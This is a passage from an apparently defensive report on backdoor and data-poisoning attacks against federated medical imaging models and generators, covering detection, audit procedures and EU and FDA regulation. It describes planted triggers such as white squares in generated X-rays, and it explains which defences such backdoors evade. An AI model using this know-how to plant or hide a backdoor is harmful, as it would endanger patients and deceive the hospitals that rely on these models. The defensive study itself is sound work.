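*BaFFLe* has participants test each new shared model on their own data during training. Their judgment depends only on that model, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation. It should work best when an attack changes the model's predictions on images that honest hospitals have, such as X-rays from a mislabelled group of patients.

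### Checking a generator

Of these protections, testing at an outside site is the easiest to apply to image generators. For an MRI-to-CT translator, the site can compare synthetic scans with real ones and calculate the radiation dose from both. A generator that starts from random numbers has no correct image for comparison, so the site can instead measure quality separately for each diagnosis, or train a classifier on the generated images and test it on real patients. The classifier test might also reveal mislabelling, which doesn't affect image quality.

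Trigger reconstruction is harder for generators than for classifiers because a generator's hidden target could be any image. For a classifier with two diagnoses, a program can try both. Some tools reconstruct triggers in a diffusion model's noise by other means, but BadRSSD largely evaded them. For a model that translates MRI to CT, a tester could search for the smallest change to an MRI that lowers the HU values in the CT, but this would find only the kind of distortion the tester had thought to look for.

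Pruning may help against a trigger in the noise or in the input MRI, if the neurons involved are inactive in ordinary use. A tester can check a noise-driven generator for inactive neurons without any patient images. But if the generator draws a white square in a quarter of its "normal" X-rays, the neurons that draw it are active in ordinary use, and pruning would not remove them. Pruning also cannot repair the generator in Jin and Li's attack, because it had no separate hidden behaviour to remove. Fine-tuning did not fix that generator's X-rays, though further honest training nearly disabled the noise triggers that Gan and colleagues planted.

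### Procedures for a consortium

Hospitals can check much of what the server cannot verify, either for themselves or for one another. A contract can limit who may write to the training folder, require two people to approve changes, and fix the number of images used to calculate each hospital's weight. It can also require hospitals to freeze the training set before the first round. That would prevent an attack that starts just before training ends, when FedDetect would have too few rounds left to suppress it. Vetting should also cover suppliers whose software runs at several hospitals.

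Inspecting images by eye takes little effort and is effective. If 15 percent of a hospital's scans carry a visible patch, a random sample of 20 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 percent carry it, a similar chance requires a sample of about 300. A program can also average thousands of images from one site. The anatomy blurs in the average, but a white square on 15 percent of the images brightens a black corner by about 38 steps on the 255-step scale. Averaging the images' frequency content could also reveal regular stripes.

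Someone outside the hospital's imaging team should choose the sample, since the attacker may work in that team. The inspector must also see the same files that the program trains on. The attested program can confirm this by checking its training files against a list of file fingerprints recorded before training. A second radiologist can relabel some images to look for false diagnoses.

Logs allow later investigation without exposing updates during training. Each hospital stores its own updates and sends the server only a fingerprint of each one, so the hospital cannot substitute a cleaner version afterwards. For a network of 134 million parameters, four hospitals and 200 rounds, the stored updates take up about 430 gigabytes in total. They can reveal patients' images just as live updates can, so the hospitals need rules on who may open them and when to delete them.

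Subtracting hospital D's updates does not fully remove its contribution, because the other hospitals have trained from a shared model that included them, and their later updates depend on D's. The reliable method is to return to a model saved before the attack and retrain without D. If the attack began in round 150 of 200, this means repeating 51 rounds. Investigators may not know when the attack began, in which case the safe choice is to restart from scratch. Faster methods subtract D's recorded updates and fine-tune the result, but they do not guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

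Synthetic images need their own review before release, label by label. One useful test is to black out the lungs and train a small classifier to predict the label from what remains. In the earlier example, 250 of 1,000 generated "normal" X-rays had the white square and none of the 1,000 pneumonia X-rays did. A classifier that used only the square could reach 62.5 percent accuracy instead of the 50 percent expected by chance, which should prompt a reviewer to inspect the corners of the images. The test would also detect accidental marks linked to a diagnosis, which the hospital would want to remove anyway.

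### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attempts to manipulate the training data, known as data poisoning (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article does not specify a test or a maximum attack success rate.

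The wording of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act does not clearly cover every attack on federated learning. The Act uses "model poisoning" for the manipulation of pre-trained components, which may not include a magnified update sent during training. The paragraph containing that term begins with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system. This phrase clearly covers an intruder at hospital D, but it may not cover a dishonest hospital that joined as a partner. The sentence on poisoning does not repeat the phrase, so a regulator could read it more broadly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

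The duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The later date applies to most diagnostic imaging models because medical devices fall under Annex I. Simple Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, are not high-risk, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems*, an article from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists.

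A system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A federation that keeps retraining its model would need to know whether further training rounds count as a significant change.

These duties may no longer apply to medical devices. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the device laws to a different part of Annex I. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, very few of the Act's provisions would then apply to the devices. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School notes that the Commission could later reinstate some requirements for medical AI. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's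 public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which has an interest in independent testing because it represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

### FDA guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses data poisoning in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the draft lists data poisoning among the threats to AI devices and defines it as the deliberate injection of inauthentic or maliciously modified data. The final version still seems to be pending. An FDA agenda puts it on the agency's B-list, and Taylor (2026) reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal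 2027, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports that FDA reviewers are asking dramatically more cybersecurity questions specific to AI devices, including questions about data poisoning, even for products that do not connect to the internet. The firm links this increase to the draft and to CR515:2025, a technical report on machine-learning devices that the FDA recognises. The agency also updated its general cybersecurity guidance for medical devices in 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that those recommendations are non-binding.

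The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative models. In August it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. An MRI-to-CT translator used to plan treatment could be such a device. A generator that hospitals use only to enlarge their training sets may not count as a medical device, and reviewers might then encounter it only when a manufacturer describes the source of its training images.
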